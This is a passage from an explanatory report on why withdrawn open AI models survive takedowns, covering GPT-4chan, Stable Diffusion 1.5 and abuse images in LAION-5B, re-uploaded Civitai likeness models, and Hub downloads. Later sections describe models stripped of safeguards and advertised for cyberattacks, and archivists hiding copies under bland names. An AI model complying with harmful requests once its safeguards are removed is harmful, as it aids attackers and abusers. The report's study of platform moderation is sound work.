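If so, GPT-4chan had exposed a flaw in the test, which Vee counts as a legitimate contribution to research. Other people needed the weights to check the result, and the block made that harder. In ykilcher's thread, a commenter who was apparently Kilcher mentioned many researchers asking for evaluations. Someone else suggested posting the model on Google Drive in the meantime.

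A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, had the opposite result. The developers trained Qwen 2.5, a newer open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on a cleaned version of the same archive of posts, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54. They suggest that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at picking out facts. The drop may also fit Kurenkov's explanation, since answering more randomly would help a model that starts below chance and hurt one that starts above it.

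Hugging Face hosts Yotsuba behind a gate, and its developers, frzr-labs, promise to grant access case by case and only to legitimate researchers, institutions and safety teams. This is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for and what Kilcher had offered to accept. However, frzr-labs also lets people try the model on its own website. Its terms forbid sending the weights to anyone "without their prior consent", which seems to let an approved researcher pass them to anyone who agrees to receive them. Yotsuba had only six downloads in the month before its page was saved, so few people were getting it from the Hub. But Yotsuba shows that blocking GPT-4chan's file did not stop others from making much the same model again.

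### When the host and the author disagree

Meta owned Galactica, but Hugging Face only hosted GPT-4chan, and it blocked the model against the wishes of its author, Kilcher. He didn't dispute Hugging Face's right to do so, writing "this is your website" and saying he would accept a refusal. But he still had the model, and Hugging Face couldn't stop him from giving it to anyone who asked.

A host's block is weaker than a withdrawal by the maker, because an author who disagrees with the takedown can supply the file again and tell followers which mirrors are genuine. A company that regrets a release will stop handing out new copies and will not help people find old ones. Kilcher's list of checksums helped people identify genuine copies until Hugging Face staff told him to remove it.

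On the other hand, a host can act when the maker sees nothing to correct. The self-correction argument assumes that a provider will regard its model's misbehaviour as a failure, but Kilcher had set out to make a model that talked like /pol/, and he was pleased with it. "AI Ethics people just mad I Rick rolled them," he tweeted on 7 June, referring to an internet prank. The model's behaviour was public, and he still didn't withdraw it. Hugging Face reacted as the argument expects a developer to, and apparently also learned the most, introducing gating that week and its first content policy in August.

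The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, defended the block the day after the final decision, arguing that "a firewall is better than no wall" until something better exists. One reader replied that sharing a model violates nobody's rights and that the blame for any harm lies with the person who causes it. This objection is partly about whether Hugging Face should have acted at all, but a private company is entitled to decide what it hosts. By then the block covered only one of several copies, so the newsletter's claim is more modest than it sounds.

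Hugging Face let Kilcher choose between keeping the page public without the weights and hiding or deleting it. Tunstall hoped he would keep it public to preserve the discussion, and Hugging Face still lists the page on Kilcher's profile. The notice that replaced the files defined misuse as intentionally generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots, although Kilcher had asked staff not to tie misuse to other sites' rules. People can download the model by torrent without seeing the notice.

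## Why do old open image models stay in use after they are replaced or deleted?

Old image models stay in use because newer versions often lack something that users want, and because anyone who has a copy can put it back online. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was released in October 2022. Stability AI published a more strictly filtered successor about a month later, and many users refused to switch. In August 2024 Runway, which had released version 1.5, deleted it from the Hugging Face Hub, but a copy was back there within ten days. Version 1.5 had over 6 million downloads in the month before it was deleted, compared with about 1,400 in total for the language model GPT-4chan when Hugging Face blocked it.

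### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into an image. It grew out of research at LMU Munich. Runway, a video software company, and Stability AI, a London start-up that supplied computing power, also took part. In 2022 the two companies disputed who had the right to release version 1.5.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that guide every step. Most such models work on a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels, according to the University of Virginia's *Image Generation Guide* (2026). A 512 by 512 pixel picture has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion works on a 64 by 64 grid with four values per point, or 16,384 numbers, and expands the result into a full picture at the end. Handling 48 times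 fewer numbers is a large part of why it runs on a home computer.

### A filter that removed too many people

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Like version 1.5, it learned from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. This time the company first filtered the images with a detector that estimates how likely each one is to be "unsafe", which mostly means sexual. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the later version 2.1 gives the cut-off as 0.1, meaning that training left out any image the detector rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe.

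Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said he wanted to prevent child abuse images. A model that has learned about both children and sexual content can combine the two. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his message: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW [sexual material]."

One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* pointed out that Midjourney, a rival that runs on its owner's servers, can train on adult images and then block prompts that ask for them. Stability AI couldn't block prompts on a downloaded model, so it had to filter the training data instead, which the reader thought harmed the pictures much more than blocking prompts would.

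Stability AI soon conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get a decent picture of a person. For version 2.1, released only weeks later, the company raised the filter's cut-off to 0.98, so that training excluded only pictures the detector rated as almost certainly adult content. The company said this still removed adult content, although such a high cut-off probably let some through.

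Some complaints were about artistic styles rather than sexual content. Many people had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", the name of a fantasy artist, to their prompts, which stopped working in version 2.0. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Stability AI had removed famous modern artists' names from the image labels. Mostaque denied it and blamed the new text encoder. Version 1.5 used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on undisclosed data that included many artists and celebrities. Version 2.0 used an open replacement from LAION, the nonprofit behind the image index, whose training data included far fewer.

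Mostaque's explanation is more convincing because a new encoder would also explain why so many unrelated prompts produced different results. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, noted that many of the old tricks had failed but that negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out, worked extremely well. Users who switched would have had to relearn how to write prompts when they had only just learned.

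Few users wanted to switch to the new model. On the main Stable Diffusion forum, the milder criticisms included "a step back" and "a regression". Others accused Stability AI of censorship, and one group planned a crowdfunding campaign for a model without restrictions.

### Why people stayed with version 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a cheap gaming card, since its roughly one billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. This can't be the main reason people preferred it to version 2.0, because Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says that 2.0 also runs on a single graphics card. Hardware matters more in the choice between version 1.5 and later models. The image-making part of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has about 8 billion parameters, or 16 gigabytes, and its text encoders need additional memory.

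The add-ons probably did more to keep people from moving to version 2.0. Hobbyists had made thousands of small adapters that teach version 1.5 a character, a style or a type of object, and most of these don't work with any other version. The reason is partly simple arithmetic. A LoRA adapter, the type that LlaSMol used with Galactica, stores a change to one of the model's tables of weights, W, as the product of two much thinner tables:

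W′ = W + BA

In version 1.5, the text encoder supplies 768 numbers for each token of the prompt, and one of the tables that receive them has 320 rows and 768 columns, or 245,760 weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the adapter needs only 4 × (320 + 768) = 4,352 numbers to adjust that table, so adapters are quick to train and easy to share. But version 2.0's encoder supplies 1,024 numbers per token, so the matching table has 1,024 columns. An adapter made for 768 columns doesn't fit that table, and its maker would have to train it again.

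Counts of these add-ons are rough. The Hub's page for Refiners' *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, a copy of the model's text encoder, shows a family of 2,755 adapters. The page for Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archived copy of the whole model, shows 1,098 fine-tuned models. The base model in both cases is presumably version 1.5 itself. The figures leave out add-ons on other sites, which had many more. Version 2.0 started with no add-ons, and each person who stayed with 1.5 gave adapter makers another reason to build for it.

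Mostaque had hoped that the community would build on the new model, which he compared to a pizza base that people could add their own toppings to. He said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. He was right, so determined users could have trained the missing material back into version 2.0, but most users found it easier to keep a model that could already produce it.

Many people stayed on version 1.5 because they wanted to make sexual images, although nobody seems to have measured how many. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, called it "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" a year after version 2.0 came out. Much of that imagery probably showed adults, and a person can want it without wishing anyone harm. But this demand also kept the model available to the small number of people who used it to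 make images of child abuse.

Users don't reject every new version. A copy of Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models on the Hub, shows how the generations compared in March 2026:

| Model | Released | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | 396,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (community copy) | October 2022 | 1.51 million |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 1.78 million |
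| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 6,760 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 86,500 |

Stable Diffusion XL had slightly more downloads than version 1.5, so people evidently will move to a larger model if they like its images. The two newest models had far fewer, though the comparison slightly favors version 1.5 because Stability AI gates both newer models, while anyone can download version 1.5 without an account. Even so, version 1.5, released in 2022, had about 17 times the downloads of its 2024 successor. About half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 total downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026).

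### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The case for deleting version 1.5 became much stronger on 20 December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel (2023) examined the model's training data, looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers looked for abuse images without viewing them. They relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a picture's fingerprint and compares it with databases of known abuse images. They also searched for pictures similar to the matches and used classifiers to find others the databases had missed. They reported their findings to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian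 Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

Thiel found over 3,200 suspected images in an index of about 5.8 billion entries, or roughly one in 1.8 million. Outside experts validated 1,008 of the images. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), Thiel said he did not think so small a share necessarily had a drastic effect on a model's output, because the model could already combine what it had learned about children and about sex. But he thought the images likely had some influence, and that repeated copies of an image reinforced the likeness of particular victims.

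LAION withdrew the dataset the day before the study came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, and noted that a substantial fraction of these links were probably dead already, because child-protection groups continually get such material taken off the web. An index of links is easier to correct than a model, because deleting an image from its website breaks the link in every copy of the index, including copies LAION doesn't know about, but doesn't change models already trained on it.

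Thiel therefore wanted action on the models as well. He wanted version 1.5 to disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, and said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download." "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection about the copies people already had.

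Stability AI replied that it hosted only filtered versions and had not released Stable Diffusion 1.5. The filter, its main remedy, was already thirteen months old. Version 2.0 was also trained on LAION-5B, but the filter had presumably removed most of the explicit images. People who wanted the old version could ignore the safer one.

### Planned deprecation

Version 1.5 stayed on the Hub for another eight months. In the summer of 2024, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner began asking companies why they still offered it. Their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), cites Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who counted over 6 million downloads of version 1.5 from the Hub in a month, more than for any other image generator there.

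Hugging Face didn't directly answer their question. A spokesperson said that the company did not tolerate child abuse material, used various safety tools and encouraged people to choose a version of Stable Diffusion that suppresses inappropriate images. Civitai, another site for sharing models, said that it didn't know what data version 1.5 had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By then, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, had documented misuse of such models.

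Runway deleted its page for the model on Thursday 29 August 2024. The next day it told reporters that this was a "planned deprecation", or retirement, of research projects it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Harris and Willner believed their questions had prompted the removal, since Harris had written to Runway only days earlier. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model.

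Both accounts could be true. Runway had moved on to video and may well have intended to clean up its old pages eventually. But it left this one alone for eight months after Thiel's study and acted within days of Harris's message, so the message probably at least determined when it acted. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) also describes this as likely but notes that nobody has confirmed it.

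Runway said only that it was retiring old code, which may have made other hosts less likely to remove the model. If it had said it was withdrawing the model because people used it to make abuse images, other hosts would have had a strong reason to follow. As it was, anyone who put the model back could reasonably feel that they were saving a useful tool from neglect. In November Thorn wrote that neither GitHub nor Civitai appeared to have taken similar action.

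### The copies on the Hub

By 7 September, nine days after the deletion, an account with a single member had put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on the Hub under almost its old name. The account describes its contents as "legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Its page resembled Runway's so closely that users could usually switch by changing one line of code. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face for another copy, from the user flishh, includes a notice that the copy mirrors the deprecated original and is not connected with Runway.

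Comfy-Org, which makes software for running image models, uploaded what it calls an archival copy of Runway's model. It acknowledges that the model is several generations behind but gives "legacy model testing" as one reason someone might still need it. One file has the same checksum as Runway's, so the two are identical, and the other is the same model at half the precision.

Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested in 2023 that platforms could keep fingerprints of misused models, as they already do for abuse images, and use them to find copies. That would catch Comfy-Org's identical file, but not the half-precision one, which has a different checksum. Platforms can find the main community copy without fingerprints, because it is on the same platform as the original and has the same name. Its download count is also public.

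The counts below come from saved copies of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page and its March 2026 list. The last column is for the inpainting model, a companion model that repaints part of an existing picture.

| Month | Version 1.5 | Inpainting model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (Runway's original) | over 6 million | |
| January 2025 (community copy) | 2.98 million | 559,000 |
| April 2025 (community copy) | 3.77 million | 3.31 million |
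| November 2025 (community copy) | 2.36 million | 476,000 |
| March 2026 (community copy) | 1.51 million | |

The count fell by about 60% from August 2024 to November 2025, and by March 2026 it was down by about 75%. These figures show that there was still demand for the model at least a year and a half after its official page was deleted, but they are a poor guide to how much the deletion reduced its use.

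Part of the fall in downloads may come from people who kept using their own copies of the model. Software often checks the Hub before loading a copy from the user's disk, so someone who ran version 1.5 every day could have added to Runway's download count every day. After the deletion, the check would fail, and software that then used the local copy would keep making pictures without being counted.

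Download counts also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to takedowns. Downloads of the inpainting model rose almost sixfold between January and April 2025 and had dropped by 86% in November. A few automated systems could cause that, and they seem a likelier explanation than hundreds of thousands of artists adopting the model and then abandoning it. Monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which had not been withdrawn, fell from 86,500 in March 2026 to 43,100 in July, according to a copy of the list *Diffusion* by the Hub user xychen0335. Interest in version 1.5 would probably have declined too if Runway had left it online.

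People could also get the model elsewhere. Comfy-Org's archive alone had 163,000 downloads in the month to March 2026, and the Hugging Face Hub's figures don't include downloads from Civitai.

### Version 2.0 disappears too

The filtered successors, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, disappeared from Stability AI's pages in late 2025. A September copy of the *stable-diffusion-2-1* page still had the files for version 2.1. The base version of 2.0 was apparently missing by 15 December, the date on an error message that a student posted on a course forum. The reason is unconfirmed.

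When a model disappears, teachers and companies routinely add a copy to their own files, for good reasons, and the maker doesn't control those copies. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a student, xzhang14, was trying to generate a picture of a mango with a wormhole in it for an exercise on food inspection. The exercise fetched the model from the Hub, which no longer had it at that address, so a member of the course staff added a copy to the course's own files.

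Stable Diffusion 2.1 had admirers three years after users had called its predecessor, version 2.0, a step back. In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, one user missed the model's "unique aesthetic" and asked for a clean, unfiltered version close to the original release. Others pointed to mirrors, and one person offered to pay for hosting. A volunteer soon put a working demo online, but it ran too slowly on ordinary processors to be useful, so he advised people to duplicate it and rent a graphics card.

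Microsoft's catalogue still listed version 2.1 in March 2026, and in July the Hub still had *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, Hugging Face's own conversion for Apple computers. But the official pages for the more heavily filtered models were gone, while the community copy of version 1.5 was easy to find and had over a million downloads a month. Whatever Stability AI intended, a newcomer looking for a small, free image model was now more likely to end up with the less filtered version 1.5.

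### Which models offenders use

Thorn reported in November 2024 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. They mostly used derivatives trained further on adult sexual images. These derivatives generally come from hobbyists and informal groups rather than companies. Thorn doesn't give version 1.5's percentage share, but says other organisations' investigations have found similar trends.

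In a June 2023 sample of these offenders' online communities, fewer than 1% of the abuse files were photorealistic AI images, and the share was still about 1% in a later update. But the proportion of AI-generated images that Thorn judged photorealistic rose from 66% in the first analysis to 82.8% in the second. Investigators trying to identify and protect children increasingly have to work out first whether an image shows a real child.

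Most of this evidence predates Runway's deletion or comes from soon after it, so it can't show whether the deletion affected offenders. There is reason to doubt that it affected them much, because many already had the model and the derivatives they preferred, and Thorn describes them as highly driven and often technically skilled. Some may since have moved to newer models that make better pictures, which would reduce their use of version 1.5 without reducing the harm.

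Thorn thinks more careful work by the original developers would also have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had taken the same care. It still regards that work as essential, and wants platforms to remove version 1.5 and its derivatives until someone has rebuilt them without the abuse images. It cites a paper that Hugging Face and Civitai helped write as evidence of a consensus among technology companies and child-safety groups that platforms should at least temporarily withdraw models capable of producing such material.

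Harris and Willner also argue for deletion on the grounds that any use of the model, even to draw a landscape, wrongs the children whose abuse was in its training data. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to take down the community copy even if every offender already has the file.

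## How do copies outlive a takedown, and how far does use fall?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned to the Hugging Face Hub because somebody had kept the files, and far less popular models have survived the same way. It is harder to say how far use falls, but takedowns probably deter many casual users and very few determined ones.

### Where the copies are

Copies of a withdrawn model can survive in six main places. A maker who deletes its own page removes none of these copies. A platform that bans the model altogether can remove more, but only from its own site.

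| Where the model survives | Could a platform-wide ban remove it? |
|---|---|
| Users' own disks | No |
| Re-uploads under new names | Yes, if staff can find them |
| File-sharing networks | No |
| Conversions to other file formats | Yes, but their checksums differ from the original's |
| Derivatives that contain most of the original | Yes, if staff can tell what they came from |
| Other companies' servers | No, though those companies may decide to follow |

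Many people have a copy on disk without having decided to keep one, because software that downloads a model from the Hub normally stores the files to avoid downloading them again.

A second copy of a model file takes up very little new space on Hugging Face's Hub, because the storage system splits files into pieces and keeps each distinct piece only once. One volunteer account there, *backups*, holds copies of 15 models or parts of models, including a 685-billion-parameter one from DeepSeek. On the account's page, the volunteer asks Hugging Face not to delete it and points out that the copies shouldn't take up extra storage. Hardly anyone uses these backups, which have listed download counts of 5 to 39. The DeepSeek copy is only a precaution for now, because DeepSeek hasn't withdrawn its model.

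File-sharing networks have no staff to receive a complaint, but nobody is responsible for keeping a file available either. A torrent works only while someone with a complete copy stays connected. Popular models are therefore fairly likely to stay available, but an obscure one can disappear when the last person sharing it stops.

Conversions make a takedown harder because a model's makers publish very few of them. Makers usually publish weights at 16 bits per number, and hobbyists round them to about 4 bits, which shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to around 4. The result behaves much like the original but no longer matches its checksum. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-2026 report, the Hub had 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to the GGUF format. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them, so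 deleting everything in its account would leave 99.8% of those conversions on the Hub.

Derivatives are even more numerous. Constellation Research, quoting the same Hugging Face report, reports 151,448 models based on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative with a full set of weights keeps most of what the original learned. Adapters such as LlaSMol, by contrast, don't work without the original weights. Further training may also have removed, weakened or worsened the fault that led to a withdrawal, so anyone who wanted to ban a withdrawn model's derivatives would have to test them or else ban harmless ones along with the rest.

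Many people now get a company's model from someone else. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups were focusing on converting, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Someone who has always downloaded a model from one of these intermediaries might not notice that its maker had withdrawn it.

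Finally, cloud companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. They are the easiest copy holders to reach, but under a permissive licence they have no reason to stop when the maker withdraws the model.

### One downloader in two thousand

A short calculation shows how few people it takes to keep a model available. Suppose that n people have downloaded it and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of ever posting a copy where strangers can get it. Each keeps the model private with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is:

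(1 − p)^n

GPT-4chan had about 1,400 downloads when Hugging Face blocked it. If one downloader in a thousand would share a copy, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^1,400, or about 25%. If one in a hundred would, the chance is less than one in a million. The chance is even at about one in two thousand, so a takedown at that stage will probably eliminate public copies only if people willing to share are rarer than that.

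The value of n is doubtful, because the Hub counts requests, not people. AI World, which publishes analyses of Hub data, notes that some users download a model repeatedly to raise its count. The inflation can be large. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which used a stricter measure, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over more than five years. By the Hub's ordinary count, one small tool for comparing sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. The Hub has grown since the period the paper covers, but growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

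If only 200 people were behind GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads, the chance that no copy gets out is a good deal higher:

| Share of downloaders who would post a copy | Chance of no public copy, 200 people | Chance of no public copy, 1,400 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 25% |
| 1% | 13% | Under one in a million |

The true n can also be higher than the count, and may keep growing after the takedown, because people who got the file from a friend or a mirror can pass it on too.

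The assumption that downloaders act independently is just as doubtful, because they react to the same news and to one another. If a model turns out to be useless, or possessing it becomes legally risky, nearly all of them may decide not to share it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and nobody knows in advance which. The chance that no copy gets out is then the average of 25% and almost zero, or about 12%. If every downloader instead had the average p of 0.55% and acted independently, the chance would be 0.04%. The simple formula can therefore greatly understate a takedown's chance of success.

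People's reactions to one another can also help keep a model available. Some people share a file because nobody else has, for instance when someone on a forum complains that the download is broken. A user of the GPT-4chan discussion page offered copies in that situation. For a model with enthusiastic users, this probably matters more than shared reluctance, and it makes complete disappearance less likely than the formula implies.

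These doubts make little difference for a model as popular as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even if its 6 million monthly downloads had come from only 60,000 people, and only one in a thousand of them would share it, a public copy would almost certainly exist. However, the formula only covers whether a copy exists, and a file gets little use if nobody can find it or trusts it enough to open it.

### Five thousand models of real people

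In 2025 a group of hobbyists made it possible to find copies of thousands of models from Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and add-ons. Users had posted tens of thousands of models there that each reproduce a particular person's likeness. Most showed female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities, and people used such models to make sexual images without the women's consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban these models.

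404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the files. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord that month, after Civitai hinted at changes, and they worked faster after the announcement. They saved models from Civitai and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred files in batches. When the article appeared, over 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face and hundreds of people still belonged to the Discord group.

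The archivists gave the copies on Hugging Face bland names, so searching the site for a celebrity wouldn't find them. They also built a website, outside Hugging Face's control, where visitors could look up a deleted model and get a link to the copy.

A journalist found the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had been studying Civitai. The researchers had a spreadsheet of the deleted models with each file's SHA256 checksum. Hugging Face could presumably use the same list to find identical files, whatever their names, and remove them. This would be an unusually easy takedown, at least until the archivists altered the files or moved to another host. 404 Media asked Hugging Face for comment several times and got no reply.

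The company's content policy prohibited sexual content made without consent, but it did not expressly prohibit models of real people, which have other uses. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well want to use them to mock him. The argument that such models have other uses is much weaker for the rest of the collection, given where it came from and whom most of it depicted.

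Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so at most about one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face by then. The deletions did reduce what a casual visitor could get, although the group was still uploading more and private copies of the others surely exist. The formula assumes that downloaders act independently, so it poorly describes the people who uploaded these 5,000 models, who were acting together. An organised group can save thousands of models that no individual user would have bothered to keep.

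This sort of model can do harm even if few people download it, because a single user with a model of one woman's face can be enough to harm her.

### WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Gemma

Large companies have had no more success in getting copies back, though they have withdrawn models for quite different reasons.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and removed the weights from Microsoft's pages within about a day. The team apologised and explained that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, a required step. It said it would finish the test and release the models again, but apparently never did. The licence allowed redistribution, and users soon posted copies and conversions. Commercial hosts sold access to the largest published version for months after the withdrawal.

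VibeVoice, which Microsoft released in August 2025, turns a script into long recordings of several people talking. In early September the company disabled the project's code page, saying people had used the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. It gave no examples, though imitating real people's voices is an obvious possibility. The page later returned without the code for generating speech. Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger model but left the smaller one available. The volunteer who runs the backup account described above also kept a copy of the larger model, and had updated it 11 days before somebody saved Hugging Face's listing.

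Microsoft had said that it would keep the code offline until it was confident that misuse was no longer possible. But it could apply that standard only to its own page, and people who had copies could keep using them.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma was the narrowest of these withdrawals. In late October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a family of open-weight models, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and said that Gemma was for developers and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions there. Developers could still reach the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

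Like Meta's closure of the Galactica demo, this was a sensible way to keep the public from trusting a model by mistake, but it wasn't what Blackburn had asked for. Google could also have closed the API and deleted the downloads, but by then it couldn't shut down Gemma on other people's computers.

### Why a missing file still puts people off

Takedowns still reduce use when copies survive, because most people never look for a mirror. They use whatever model their software, course or tutorial downloads by default. If the download fails, they have to work out why, find another copy, decide whether to trust it and change a setting or a line of code. Some will give up at each step, and others will switch to a different model that does the job well enough.

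Hugging Face's figures suggest that these defaults are strong. The AI Wire reports that, in Hugging Face's mid-2026 analysis, 1.5% of the Hub's repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, although developers had added about half a million repositories that year. Only one of the 25 most downloaded models was also among the 25 that users had marked as favourites.

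theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives a plausible explanation. Downloads collect around small, stable models that developers have already built into working systems, while favourites collect around new and famous ones. As the firm puts it, "launch momentum is temporary, but integration creates persistence." A business that put a text-comparison tool into its product in 2022 has little reason to reconsider the choice every year.

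These figures are only indirect evidence about takedowns, because much of the traffic is automated and nobody has tested the effect of deleting the top models. Still, the figures make it likely that most downloads come from a few well-known addresses, and that closing one would interrupt a lot of use, at least for a while.

Another figure from the same analysis is less reliable. The analysis found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while Hugging Face's March report had put the share at about half. The Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million model repositories in the first seven months of the year. Even if nobody had downloaded any of the new ones, the share could have risen only to about 60%, so the two reports must have used different counting methods. Both show that use is very concentrated. According to the March report, the top 200 models accounted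 for 49.6% of downloads.

The concentration of downloads also makes review more manageable for a platform. One and a half per cent of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories. At twenty minutes each, eight or nine people could review them all in a year. They would miss the thousands of little-used models of real people, but they would cover almost everything that ordinary users download.

How far use falls after a takedown also depends on how soon somebody provides a new default copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5's downloads fell 60%, but they might have fallen much further if the community copy hadn't been on the same platform under nearly the same name. GPT-4chan's users, by contrast, had to find a torrent. A platform that removes a model but allows an obvious replacement loses much of the benefit of removing it.

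Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and then fades, lasting about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites. A takedown on the first day can therefore prevent most of the downloads a typical model would ever have had. A takedown a year later prevents few, and any drop in use that follows may be mostly the ordinary decline. But the rare models that become part of other people's software can keep gaining users for years, so a late takedown can still prevent some new use.

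### One model removed, similar ones left up

Platforms can reduce use this way only if they remove the models, and Hugging Face has recently done so inconsistently. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight language model, that somebody had stripped of its safeguards and advertised for offensive cyber operations. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found comparable models still available in November. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, behind a form asking users to accept conditions. Other uploaders openly advertised their models for cyberattacks, and the makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware.

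Hugging Face didn't answer when asked why it had removed one and not the others. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of that. In July, the Hub had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Some users want a model that doesn't lecture them or refuse innocent questions. Security firms also have a legitimate interest in offensive tools, because clients pay them to attack the clients' own systems and report weaknesses.

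Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". That fairly describes what most users probably get, but it reveals little about the models whose makers advertise ransomware, which seem to fall squarely within the policy. Andy Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt torn about whether platforms should host such models.

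The removed model was named for its purpose. If that is why Hugging Face removed it, uploaders could avoid removal by choosing a less descriptive name, like the ones the Civitai archivists used. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it would take much more work to apply because somebody would have to test each model.

How much harm the models can do depends on how capable they are. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once its restrictions were gone. Exploits for known vulnerabilities are less useful to an attacker because many users will already have installed the fix. But an attacker can automate repeated attempts, which makes a 12% success rate quite high.

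A July 2026 investigation by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face with a photograph of a woman and a plain request to remove her clothes, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Seven of the top nine complied. Only 3% of all the tools the group audited had any moderation. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

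These tools were Spaces, which Hugging Face runs on its own servers and can switch off for everyone at once. The difficulty of recalling copies therefore doesn't excuse the lack of moderation. AI Forensics examined the part of the platform where withdrawal works best, and Hugging Face had evidently made little use of it there.

The European Union was close to banning apps that undress people when the findings came out. Stan reports that AI Forensics was concerned such a ban would miss tools like these, which don't need to be apps in the usual sense.

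### Who gives up and who doesn't

A takedown is least likely to stop the people who most want a model. For example, the Civitai group wrote its own upload software and built a search site. The users who remain after a takedown are therefore fewer but tend to be more determined. If the most determined users are also the most dangerous, harm will fall by less than use does.

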